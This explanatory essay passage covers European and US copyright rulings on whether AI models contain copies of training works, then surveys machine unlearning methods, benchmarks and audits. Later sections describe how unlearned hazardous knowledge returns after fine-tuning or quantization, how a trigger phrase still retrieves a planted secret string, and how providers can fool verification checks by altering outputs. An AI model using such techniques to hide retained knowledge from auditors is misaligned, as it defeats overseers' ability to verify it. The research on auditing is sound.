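The comparison is persuasive for songs the model reproduces, but weaker for the model as a whole. An MP3 file encodes one song and exists to play it, whereas a model's weights combine the effects of an entire collection, most of which may be impossible to recover. The court considered only six songs and did not need to decide how much of the model consisted of copies.

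No copyright exception covered Suno's copying. EU law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns, but only if they have lawful access to the works. The court found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around the site's download restrictions. For the copying in the United States, the court applied American law, analyzed fair use over 30 pages, and found against Suno there too.

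Under the court's order, Suno may no longer offer the songs to the public and must tell GEMA how much it has earned. The court will set damages once GEMA has those figures. The Freelance mentions no order to destroy the model. As of early September, Suno could still appeal.

Suno could use a filter to keep the six songs out of the model's outputs, but the songs would remain in the weights, and the court had found that memorizing the songs and offering the model were separate infringements. To be sure of complying, Suno might have to withdraw the model from Germany, retrain it without the songs, or try machine unlearning. The finding that the model contains copies could therefore force a change to the model even without a deletion order.

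### Getty, and an EU case that may not settle the point

The English High Court had come to a different conclusion in November 2025, in a case that the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that it had to contain a copy, or have once contained one, and that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue.

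The Freelance writes that the Munich court directly contradicted this ruling. The two courts do disagree about how to describe a model, but they were also ruling on different arguments. GEMA argued that the model contained songs, and could show that it reproduced them. Getty argued that the model should count as an infringing copy because training it would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. Getty did not contend that the weights stored its photos. If its argument had succeeded, it would have applied to every model trained on Getty's photos, whether or not the model could reproduce any of them.

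The EU's Court of Justice received its first case on generative AI from a court in Budapest, where the publisher Like Company had sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. In a nonbinding opinion of November 3 in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. He considered them hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discussed them anyway, but warned that some of his views on these matters were provisional. He treated training on works as involving acts of reproduction and discussed the trained model separately.

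If the Court follows his advice, it will decide the case without settling whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The Munich and London rulings would then remain the main European decisions on that question for some time.

The part of the case that Szpunar considered relevant concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up web pages when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them. An article can shape such an answer without having been in the training data, so a publisher that objects needs Google to stop fetching the article. Deleting or retraining the model would not help, because the chatbot could look the article up again.

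### Anthropic's pirated library

A US judge assumed that Anthropic's Claude models contained copies of books and still held that training the models was lawful. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections in 2021 and 2022, and later bought and scanned millions of printed books. It kept the files in a central library and trained its models on selections from them. Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued the company in 2024.

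Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025 that fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, covered Anthropic's training, which he called "exceedingly transformative". He found that the doctrine also covered the scanning of books Anthropic had bought, but not the pirated copies the company had downloaded to build its library.

The authors argued that each model had kept compressed copies of their books. Alsup accepted this for the sake of argument in his ruling, and the Munich court later used much the same premise against Suno. The premise did not help the authors, because they did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. Anthropic had put software between the model and the public to prevent that, and Alsup observed that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

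Anthropic still risked enormous damages over the pirated library, and it settled. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works before legal fees. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with copies made from them. It must do so within 30 days after the final judgment, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence.

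The settlement requires Anthropic to delete the pirated files but not to destroy or retrain any model. This follows Alsup's ruling that the library was unlawful but the training was not. The settlement releases Anthropic only from claims over past conduct, does not license future training and leaves authors free to sue over what the models produce. The payment removes more of Anthropic's gain than the deletion does. At $3,000 a book, the company paid far more than it had saved by not buying copies, although it kept whatever head start the pirated books had given it.

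A court could have gone further in a case where the training itself was unlawful. Section 503 of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 503) lets a judge impound infringing material while a lawsuit is pending. In a final judgment, the judge may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of copyright. The order can also cover plates, molds, film negatives and other articles that can be used to reproduce such copies.

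A model could fit into this list in two ways. If it has memorized a book, it may be a copy, since the Act defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive the work, directly or with the help of a machine. Or it may be more like a printing plate, an article for producing further copies. *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models under this section when it sued the company in 2023.

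Both arguments depend on an infringement, and Alsup's ruling on training would have made one difficult to establish in *Bartz*. Under the section, a judge also "may" order destruction but doesn't have to. The words "other reasonable disposition" might allow a milder order, such as one to make the model forget the book.

### Memorization as a legal dividing line

Memorization has advantages as a legal test. It ties the remedy to a particular person or work, and people can often demonstrate memorization by getting the model to produce the text or song. The test also avoids destroying a useful model over data that nobody can recover from it.

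A model may have gained an ability from data it can't reproduce. Two companies might, for example, train music models on the same 10,000 songs without permission. One removes duplicates first, because models tend to memorize repeated data, and its model can't reproduce any of the songs. The other keeps the duplicates, and its model can reproduce six. Both models write equally good music. On the Munich court's reasoning, only the second model contains copies, so the test separates the companies by how carefully they trained, even though both gained the same ability from the songs.

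Similarly, in the Getty case, some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with a version of Getty's watermark, which is hard to explain unless the model had learned from many of Getty's photos. That was not enough to make the model a copy of any photo. The judge found that some of the watermarks infringed Getty's trademarks, but trademark law protects the mark and has little to do with the value of the pictures.

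The test can also lead to too broad a remedy. If six songs make a model an infringing copy, and nobody can remove them cleanly, an order to destroy the copy would destroy everything else the model had learned. Wilf-Townsend raises the same objection to the FTC's orders. The result may also depend on who does the testing. An outsider who can only type questions into a chatbot has to get past its filters, while the developer can examine the weights directly. A failure to extract anything is therefore much better evidence that the model doesn't contain the work if the testers had full access.

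American judges have disagreed about whether gains from training should matter legally when the model's output copies nothing. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case against Meta. Meta won, but Chhabria thought that authors in other cases might succeed by showing that a model floods the market with competing books, even if it never repeats a line of theirs. Alsup had rejected this kind of argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. Chhabria's approach fits the two music companies better, because it is based on what the model can do with what it learned. But it requires evidence about markets, and it would help more with an infringement claim than with deciding what to delete.

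Memorization therefore seems to be a reasonable test when the aim is to stop a model from revealing someone's data or reproducing someone's work, but it is a poor test for taking away what the developer gained. For that, a regulator needs to examine training records as well as outputs to find out what went into the model. In Grok's case, the DPC could find that X had no right to train on Europeans' posts, and also that nobody can extract them from the model. It could then fine X, but the reasoning in the EDPB's opinion would make it hard to justify deleting a model that had become better at conversation by training on those posts.

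## Making a language model forget Harry Potter, and the tests that followed

The Munich court found six songs in Suno's model. If Suno could remove them and keep everything else, it would not have to withdraw the model or train a new one. The surest way to do this is exact unlearning, which gives the same result as retraining without the data. But it is hard to do for much less than the cost of full retraining.

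### Splitting the data in advance

In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training, the sharding method that Xue and colleagues describe. Each sub-model trains on one of several equal, randomly chosen shards and exchanges nothing with the others, so a deleted photo can have influenced only one sub-model. The sub-models vote on how to classify a new picture.

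The developer also trains each sub-model on its shard one slice at a time, and saves a copy before adding each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy trained without the photo. On average, this saves at most a third of the retraining work for a single deletion.

With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data. Several deletions usually hit several shards. A random request misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so a batch of K requests misses it with probability 0.95^K, and the expected number of shards to retrain is

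20 × (1 − 0.95^K)

Ten requests affect about 8 shards. Fifty affect about 18.5, which means retraining on 92% of the data. Handling the fifty one at a time would take as much computation as two and a half full retrainings, since each request requires retraining on 5% of the data. Batching requests therefore saves computation, although the GDPR generally gives a company only about a month to respond. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once a batch contains more than about three requests per shard.

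More shards would make retraining faster, but each sub-model would then learn from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the model's top five guesses missed the right label for an additional 19% of pictures.

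Random deletion requests are the hard case. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting data from the people most likely to request deletion into separate, small shards. A developer could likewise give each data supplier its own shards. If Clarifai had done this in 2014, it could have thrown away the sub-models trained on OkCupid's photos and kept the rest, though it would have needed a record of where every photo came from.

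SISA does not suit a large language model. Sharding would replace the model's single network with 20 weaker ones, all of which would have to run to produce each word. A famous story also appears in reviews, quotations and fan sites across all the shards. Bogen and colleagues add that nobody can convert a model to SISA after training, and give the example of Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights.

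Starting every sub-model from the same pretrained network recovers much of the lost accuracy. In one of Bourtoule and colleagues' tests, with ten shards, the loss shrank to about four points. But the guarantee then covers only the later training, so whatever the shared network learned remains. Researchers still use SISA for image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), but for language models they have mostly turned to approximate methods.

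### The Harry Potter experiment of 2023

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made the best-known early attempt. They tried to remove the Harry Potter books from the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a language model whose weights Meta had published.

The obvious idea is to run training backwards, changing the weights so that the correct next word becomes less likely. Eldan and Russinovich explain why this works badly. Suppose Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is". Penalizing the model for continuing with "Harry" mainly damages its knowledge of how people introduce themselves. If the passage is about Harry's best friends, pushing down "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely answer. They wanted to give the model a plausible alternative for every word instead, namely the word that a model without the books would have predicted.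 They did this in four steps:

1. They trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books, until it produced Harry Potter details at the slightest hint. If this copy scored a word higher than the original model did, the word was probably specific to the books.
2. They had GPT-4 list names and expressions peculiar to the books, about 1,500 in all, with neutral substitutes such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They put the substitutes into the text and recorded how the original Llama 2 scored each possible next word.
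3. From each of these scores they subtracted five times the amount, if any, by which the extra-trained copy scored the word higher. The word with the highest remaining score became the new target.
4. They fine-tuned the original Llama 2 on the unaltered books with the new targets, for about 150 steps.

The fine-tuning took one or two GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while Meta had needed more than 184,000 to train the model. The probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to zero. When prompted to name Harry Potter's two best friends, the fine-tuned model answered "a talking cat and a dragon". Eldan and Russinovich also measured "familiarity" by having GPT-4 grade the model's responses to 300 prompts about the books. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, but results on seven general benchmarks dropped by at most 2.6 percentage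 points.

The researchers did find some leaks. For example, the model still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. They warned that their prompts might miss knowledge that a more determined tester could extract, and published the model so that others could try.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) took up the invitation to test the unlearned model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Its familiarity with Harry Potter stayed below the original model's in their tests, so the unlearning had some effect. But it did about as well as the original on trivia questions about the books, and slightly better when it had to give short answers. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could pick out the right answers to easy questions as accurately as it could with the original. When the team fine-tuned the model on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the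 books, familiarity returned almost to the original level. The unlearning had also made the model less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology.

Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score made this method look more effective than it was. A model scores high by writing names and terms from the books, which is exactly what the fine-tuning discouraged. Answering a trivia question is a different task. Results in other languages are mixed. Lynch and colleagues got low familiarity scores in Russian, where Llama 2 was weak to begin with, but *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) easily obtained facts about the characters by asking in Russian.

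Some of the replacement answers were false. According to *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), the model answered that there was no book series called Harry Potter and attributed one of the books to a "Chris Moriarty". Such errors are harmless to a famous novelist, but invented facts about a private person who had asked a company to erase their data could be worse than the original ones.

### How the main approximate methods work

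Developers of later methods have mostly looked for other ways to push a model away from the unwanted data. Gradient ascent is the backwards training that Eldan and Russinovich rejected. It reverses one sign in the ordinary training step:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient

The model's error on the passages to be forgotten then grows, and the formula sets no limit on that growth. Researchers therefore usually combine this method with ordinary training on a retain set, data the model should still handle well.

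Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It adapts a technique for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, but treats the passages to be forgotten as worse answers and supplies no better ones. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a passage, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO minimizes

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. As r approaches zero, the curve flattens and the push weakens. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the push falls to about a fifth of its initial strength by the time the passage is ten billion times less likely than before. A 500-token passage reaches that point when the probability of each token drops by only about 5%.

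Other methods change the model's internal representations. As text passes through a network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to move the activations at certain layers toward a random direction when it processes unwanted text, and aims to leave them unchanged for other text. The later layers then receive little useful information when the unwanted subject comes up.

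*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared these families and found that methods that push the outputs away from the old answers, such as NPO, generally held up better when someone trained the model on the forgotten subject again. Methods like RMU held up better against fine-tuning on unrelated subjects. A developer who publishes the weights can't know which kind of training other people will do.

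### What TOFU and MUSE measure

After the Harry Potter experiment, researchers wanted tests that did not depend on a handful of prompts. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, whom no model could already know about, and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the full set. The task was then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy without those authors, so the benchmark applies the retraining standard directly.

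TOFU calculates a truth ratio for every question about an author the model was meant to forget. This is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded right answer. The ratio is low if the model has retained the answer. A statistical test then checks whether the ratios from the unlearned model and the comparison model could plausibly come from the same distribution. TOFU calls the resulting p-value "forget quality". A value below 0.05 means the two models are easy to tell apart.

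The team tried four basic methods, including gradient ascent, and none could make a model forget even two authors; for Llama 2, forget quality never rose above 0.01. Some runs scored well with more authors to forget, but only because the model had become unusable. One answer about an author's career ended in "running running running".

A later method, described in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), did far better on the two-author task, with a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1. But forget quality is a p-value, and a high p-value only means that the test detected no difference, here on 40 questions. The model had also learned the invented facts during brief fine-tuning, and they may be easier to remove than facts it met throughout its original training. TOFU has nevertheless become the "de facto testbed" for language models, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025).

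*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real texts against six criteria. Three reflect what the data owner would want: the model should not recite the text, answer questions about it, or show signs of having trained on it. The other three concern the developer, who wants the model to keep its other abilities, even after large deletions and successive requests.

They tested eight methods on BBC news articles and on the Harry Potter books. For the books, they took a model that had never trained on them and fine-tuned it on the books and a fan wiki. They fine-tuned a comparison model on the wiki alone. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely a model's words match the correct ones. A successful method should score close to the comparison model, shown in the second row.

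| Model | Reciting the books | Questions about the books | Questions about the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on books and wiki | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Trained on wiki only | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After NPO with a retain set | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| After a version of the 2023 method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model. NPO came close to the comparison model on the books but lost much of the model's knowledge of the wiki. A simplified version of the 2023 method stopped almost all the recitation but left the knowledge nearly intact, which agrees with the trivia results of Lynch and colleagues. That could be enough under a legal test based on memorization, like the Munich court's, but the developer would still have most of what the model had learned from the books.

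Unlearning can also reveal that text was removed. If a method suppresses the text too strongly, the model assigns it a lower probability than text it was never trained on. Only plain gradient ascent came close to passing the test for this, and only on the news articles, where it had again reduced the model's other scores to zero.

The models also lost more of their other knowledge when Lee, Huang and colleagues increased the news articles to be forgotten from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. Four deletions in a row had a similar effect. A company that received new deletion requests every month would soon have to retrain its model anyway.

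### Forgotten material that came back

A low score after unlearning may mean that the information is gone, or only that the model has stopped using it. One way to find out is to train the model a little more and see how quickly the knowledge returns. Relearning from the 8,000 sentences in Lynch and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence by itself, because the sentences came from the books and would teach any model something about them. A proper control is a model that never had the knowledge, trained on the same sentences.

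Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, and the bilingual model appeared from its outputs to have forgotten Korean.

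The team then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. The same happened with models that were supposed to have forgotten multiplication and division. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same English-only outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from its old weights.

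This is strong evidence against judging unlearning by outputs alone, which is all an outsider who can only query a model can do. The models were tiny, but the team gave unlearning an unrealistically good chance by having it copy a retrained model. A real developer wouldn't have a retrained model, because if it did, it wouldn't need unlearning.

Extra training can reverse unlearning even when it isn't about the forgotten subject. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) examined two methods for removing hazardous knowledge, including RMU, and found that retraining on harmless data undid the effect. A customer who fine-tuned an unlearned model for some ordinary job might therefore reverse a deletion without knowing there had been one.

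Compression can do something similar. Developers often round a model's weights, a process called quantization, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. With four bits per weight, for example, only 16 values are possible. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.39. Both round to 0.4, so that weight ends up the same as it would have without unlearning. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study that reported that quantization caused a "catastrophic failure" of unlearning. Methods that change the weights very little, to protect the rest of the model, are presumably the most vulnerable.

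### Filtering the data, or distilling a fresh model

The English-only model is an example of data filtering, in which the developer removes unwanted material before training. The model therefore has no old knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance*, a study cited in *RA²* (2026), reports that filtering builds "tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models.

Someone has to identify the material before it can be filtered out. Lee, Foote and colleagues consider precise filtering of a whole subject, such as cyberweapons, impractical at the scale of today's training data. Excluding an unauthorized source should be easier, because the developer needs only a record of where each item came from. But filtering doesn't help with an existing model unless the developer is willing to retrain it.

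Their alternative for existing models is to suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distill the result into a fresh model that starts from random weights. The fresh model learns the abilities the old one still shows but little of the suppressed one. In several of the tests on Korean and arithmetic, it relearned the missing ability almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

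Training a fresh model is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They set the starting weights to

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

and trained the damaged model to match the suppressed one. A larger α wipes out more of the old weights, which makes the forgetting more durable and the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing, and the team had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

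These are the strongest positive results in this line of work, though the test on a more realistic model was less impressive. On Google's Gemma 2, which has two billion weights, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to restore but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by almost 5%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The team thinks the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

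It is also unclear how much distillation would help with unauthorized data. These experiments were designed to remove an ability, whatever data it came from. A new model distilled from an old one can keep everything the unauthorized data contributed to the old model's other abilities. If Paravision had suppressed its old model's recognition of Ever users and distilled the rest, much of the new model's accuracy would still have come from their photos.

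Large models remain mostly untested. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026) compares five methods on models with seven and eight billion weights, while the largest Llama 3 has about 50 times as many. It grades each method by the most successful of several attempts to extract the knowledge, which is a sensible way to test a deletion. *Unlearning in LLMs* (January 2026), a survey, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods give up some practicality, completeness or robustness.

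### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning arises because people use the word both for removing the data's influence from the weights and for suppressing certain outputs.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) used guardrails to make Llama 2 respond as if it didn't know Harry Potter. Given a sentence about Hagrid and his magical creatures, the model responded, "I don't think I've ever heard of that before". The paper counts this as correct unlearning, which it is if judged by outputs, but the books still influenced the model's weights as much as before.

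Which goal matters depends on the legal duty. If a law requires a company to remove someone's data from a model, Bogen and colleagues doubt that suppression would satisfy that law. If the complaint is about what the model produces, suppression may be enough, though it will never be perfect. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man must be able to recognize him, so the system as a whole still contains information about him.

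A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and retrain, but the model might still learn what he looks like from photos of people in Spider-Man costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue might work, but the model would be much worse. Even after a successful removal, a user can paste the missing information into a prompt, and the model can use it as if it had never been removed.

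Both approaches also fail to control what a model can infer from the data that remains. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user then enters the person's age, address and other public facts, and asks about their health. The model may guess correctly from patterns in the other people's records. A filter would have to recognize the guess as private information about a real person, and a second deletion request would achieve nothing because the developer has already deleted all of the person's data.

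## Proving that a model has forgotten

Suppose a woman asks a face recognition company to delete her photos, and the company replies that it has retrained its model without them. She is the data owner and the company is the model provider. Any evidence beyond the company's word has to come from an auditor, who might be a regulator, an outside expert, or the woman herself if she has suitable software.

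A dishonest provider could skip the unlearning and claim to have done it. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives two motives for this: unlearning takes computing time, and the model may get worse without the data. The woman is unlikely to notice, since one person's photos hardly change how such a model behaves. A sworn certification, like those the FTC accepts, doesn't help if an honest provider wrongly believes its unlearning method worked.

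Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues explain in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* why some obvious solutions fail. The provider could prove that it ran an agreed deletion program, but this means little if nobody knows what data the model was trained on. Even if the provider also proves how it trained the model, it could add the photos back in the next update. The evidence therefore has to cover the original training, the deletion and every later update.

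### What an audit can measure

An auditor can test the retraining standard with a guessing game. Someone hands the auditor a model, and the auditor has to say whether it is unlearned or was retrained without the data. The true positive rate is the share of unlearned models that the auditor correctly calls unlearned. The false positive rate is the share of retrained models that the auditor wrongly calls unlearned. If the unlearning method meets the standard with parameters ε and δ, then for any test at all

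true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

This is the definition of the retraining standard, where S is the set of models that the auditor calls unlearned. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an auditor who wrongly calls 1% of the retrained models unlearned can correctly identify at most 1.1% of the unlearned ones, which is hardly better than guessing.

Suppose an auditor correctly identifies 20% of the unlearned models with a false positive rate of 1%. If δ is zero, e^ε must be at least 0.20 / 0.01 = 20, so ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. A provider that promised an ε of 1 would therefore have failed to meet that guarantee.

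The result is only a lower bound. A better test might catch 60% of the unlearned models at the same false positive rate, which would raise the bound to ln 60, or about 4.1. An audit can therefore show that unlearning failed but cannot prove that it worked, because nobody can try every possible test.

Sampling error also weakens the bound. If the auditor measured the 20% and the 1% on only 100 models of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be 13% and 5%, which would put the bound below 1. The rates also describe an unlearning method over many runs, but the woman in the example is concerned only with a single model, which has no true positive rate of its own.

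### Auditing the unlearning methods

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo ran a large audit of this kind (*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*). They set aside some of the data as candidates for deletion and divided it into small batches. In each run, they trained a model on a random half of the batches, together with the data not set aside, and then unlearned those batches. The model never saw the other half. The auditor received the unlearned model and guessed which batches had been in the training data, but could skip any it was unsure about. If the unlearning had worked, about half the guesses should have been right. They converted any excess of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε, with 95% confidence.

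Certified methods come with a mathematical proof that they meet the standard for some ε and δ. The two that the team tested add carefully measured random noise to the weights, and both did well, with bounds on ε close to zero in most settings. Heuristic methods have no such proof, and most of them did badly. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories, the bound was 81.5 for a method that just trains the model further on the remaining data, and 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by the same kind of training. These values are far too high to offer any protection, since at an ε of 4.6 an auditor can already catch every unlearned model while wrongly flagging only 1% of the retrained ones.

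The method with the worst bound, 142.5, does have a proof. It estimates how the weights would have differed without the data. The proof assumes that the model's error is a convex function of the weights, shaped like a single bowl, which isn't true of neural networks. A regulator who accepted the proof without checking this assumption would have approved the least effective method in the comparison.

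Passing the audit can be weak evidence that a model has forgotten. Gradient ascent had a bound of 79.5 on the photos, but only 0.17 when the team used it to make a small language model forget some of Shakespeare's characters. For one of the certified methods, the bound stayed near zero even when the team set the promised ε as high as 100,000, a value that gives no meaningful guarantee. The method may remove data much better than its proof guarantees, or the audit may have been too weak to detect what remained. The gap between the promised and measured values was much smaller for simple models with convex error functions.

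This audit would take too much computation for a large model. For the heuristic methods, the auditor needed 50 rounds of training and unlearning to calibrate the test and ten more to run it, all on small networks. This kind of audit is therefore more useful to a regulator deciding which methods to accept than to a person asking about a single deletion.

### Membership inference

The guesses in that audit came from membership inference. A model usually makes smaller errors on items it trained on, so in the simplest version the auditor guesses that an item was in the training data if the model's error on it is below some threshold. This works badly for easy items, which a model may get right without having seen them.

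A stronger version, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), sets a separate standard for each item. The auditor trains some reference models with the item and others without it, and records the probability p that each assigns to the right label. The auditor then converts each p into a score, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 1, fits a bell curve to each group's scores, and checks which curve better fits the audited model's score. Suppose models trained with a photo typically give the right label a probability of 99%, a score of 4.6, and those trained without it give 90%, a score of 2.2. If the audited model gives 98%, its score is 3.9, which suggests that the photo still affects the model.

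Testing a finished model requires no preparation before training, which is a great advantage for people who never knew that a company had their data. But the auditor needs many reference models, or at least a fair comparison group. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) compares the usual audits, in which auditors randomly choose which items enter the training data, to randomized controlled trials. Outsiders testing a finished model can't make that random choice. If they compare news articles from before its training with articles published afterwards, for example, the model may do worse on the later ones simply because they discuss new events. The paper found that audits that don't account for such differences can greatly overestimate leakage. An auditor could therefore wrongly accuse a provider of failing to delete something.

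The opposite error is also common with language models. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* developed a stricter version of the likelihood ratio attack, which still detected supposedly unlearned texts with very high confidence. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave the auditor full access to the weights. Privacy law prevents researchers from publishing real people's records for such tests, so the experiment trained a model on invented personal details and then applied several unlearning methods. The auditor could still extract some of the details.

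A check may also test for the wrong thing. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) distinguishes record deletion, which removes the influence of a particular document, from content erasure, which makes a piece of text unrecoverable whatever its source. In one experiment, a language model had learned to produce a secret string after a trigger phrase. The experimenters ran an unlearning method until a standard check for verbatim recall no longer detected the string, but the trigger phrase still retrieved it every time. The documents that taught the model this link looked ordinary, so they had stayed in the retain set, and unlearning had actively preserved what they taught. Xue and colleagues similarly cite a study in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another.

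### Planted markers

A data owner who plans ahead can make the test much easier. Before handing over her photos, the woman could add a small pattern of pixels to some of them and give those photos a wrong label. A model that trains on them learns to connect the pattern with the wrong label. After asking for deletion, she can submit new pictures with the pattern to the model. If it still gives the wrong label, it hasn't forgotten her photos.

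This requires very little of the owner, and it works well for detecting a provider that does nothing. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on three sets of small images, the chance of mistaking an unchanged model for an unlearned one was less than one in a billion billion. But the OkCupid users could not have used it, because they would have needed to plant the markers before anyone took their photos. Providers may object because the markers are deliberately false training data, and a malicious user could plant enough of them to damage the model.

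The provider can build in markers of its own. *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) hides numerical keys in a small set of extra weights attached to an image model. Each key makes the model behave as if it had forgotten certain categories, and an authority with the original private weights can check which key the provider has used. The provider has to train all this in advance, and the tests covered only small image collections. The authority can confirm that the provider is using the promised key, but changing keys leaves the underlying model as it was, so the data may still influence the main weights.

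### Comparing a model's internal activations

All checks that rely on a model's answers share a weakness, which is that the provider controls those answers. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) demonstrated this in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* by altering only the final responses of several image models and leaving their internal processing unchanged. Three common checks, including the likelihood ratio attack, wrongly accepted 97.0% of these submissions when the request was to forget a whole category, such as all pictures of one person, and 97.7% when it was to forget individual pictures.

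Their alternative compares activations in the original model with those in the unlearned one. For each picture, the auditor measures whether different units become active, how far the activations have moved, whether the same other pictures still have the most similar activations, and whether the picture's activations still resemble those of others of its kind. The auditor also measures pictures the model was supposed to keep, because any further training moves activations a little. The model passes if at least two of the four measures changed more for the deleted pictures than chance would explain.

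This check gave the right verdict for 98.9% of the category requests and 94.9% of the individual ones, and caught more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. It took 4.37 seconds on a small network, compared with 91.2 seconds for an earlier method that also looks inside the model. The provider doesn't need to prepare anything before training, but it has to keep the original model and the pictures due for deletion until the audit is over, which delays part of the deletion.

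In their accuracy figures, Zhou and colleagues counted a verdict as right if the check accepted a model on which the provider had actually run an unlearning method, and some of those methods were approximate. The check can therefore confirm that the provider ran an unlearning method on the right data, but not that the result meets the retraining standard. It can also accept incomplete unlearning. When the provider retrained models but left out only three quarters of the pictures it was asked to remove, the check still accepted 65% of them.

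### Why the weights are not enough

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor can't establish whether a model has forgotten the photos by retraining it without them and comparing the two models. They argue that this can't work even in principle, even with a complete copy of the weights, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

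The reason is that, in practice, training averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and uses that average to take one step. In a model with a single weight, two photos with gradients of 2 and 4 average 3. Another two with gradients of 1 and 5 also average 3, so they move the weight by the same amount. An exact match is much harder to find with millions of weights, but Thudi and colleagues found batches that matched closely enough on standard models and datasets. A provider could then claim that its existing model came from a dataset without the woman's photos, and no one could disprove the claim from the weights.

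Researchers have illustrated the difficulty of proving that a model has forgotten data with a castle built from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder can hand over an identical spare from someone else and leave the castle alone. Nobody can tell from the finished castle whose brick is in it.

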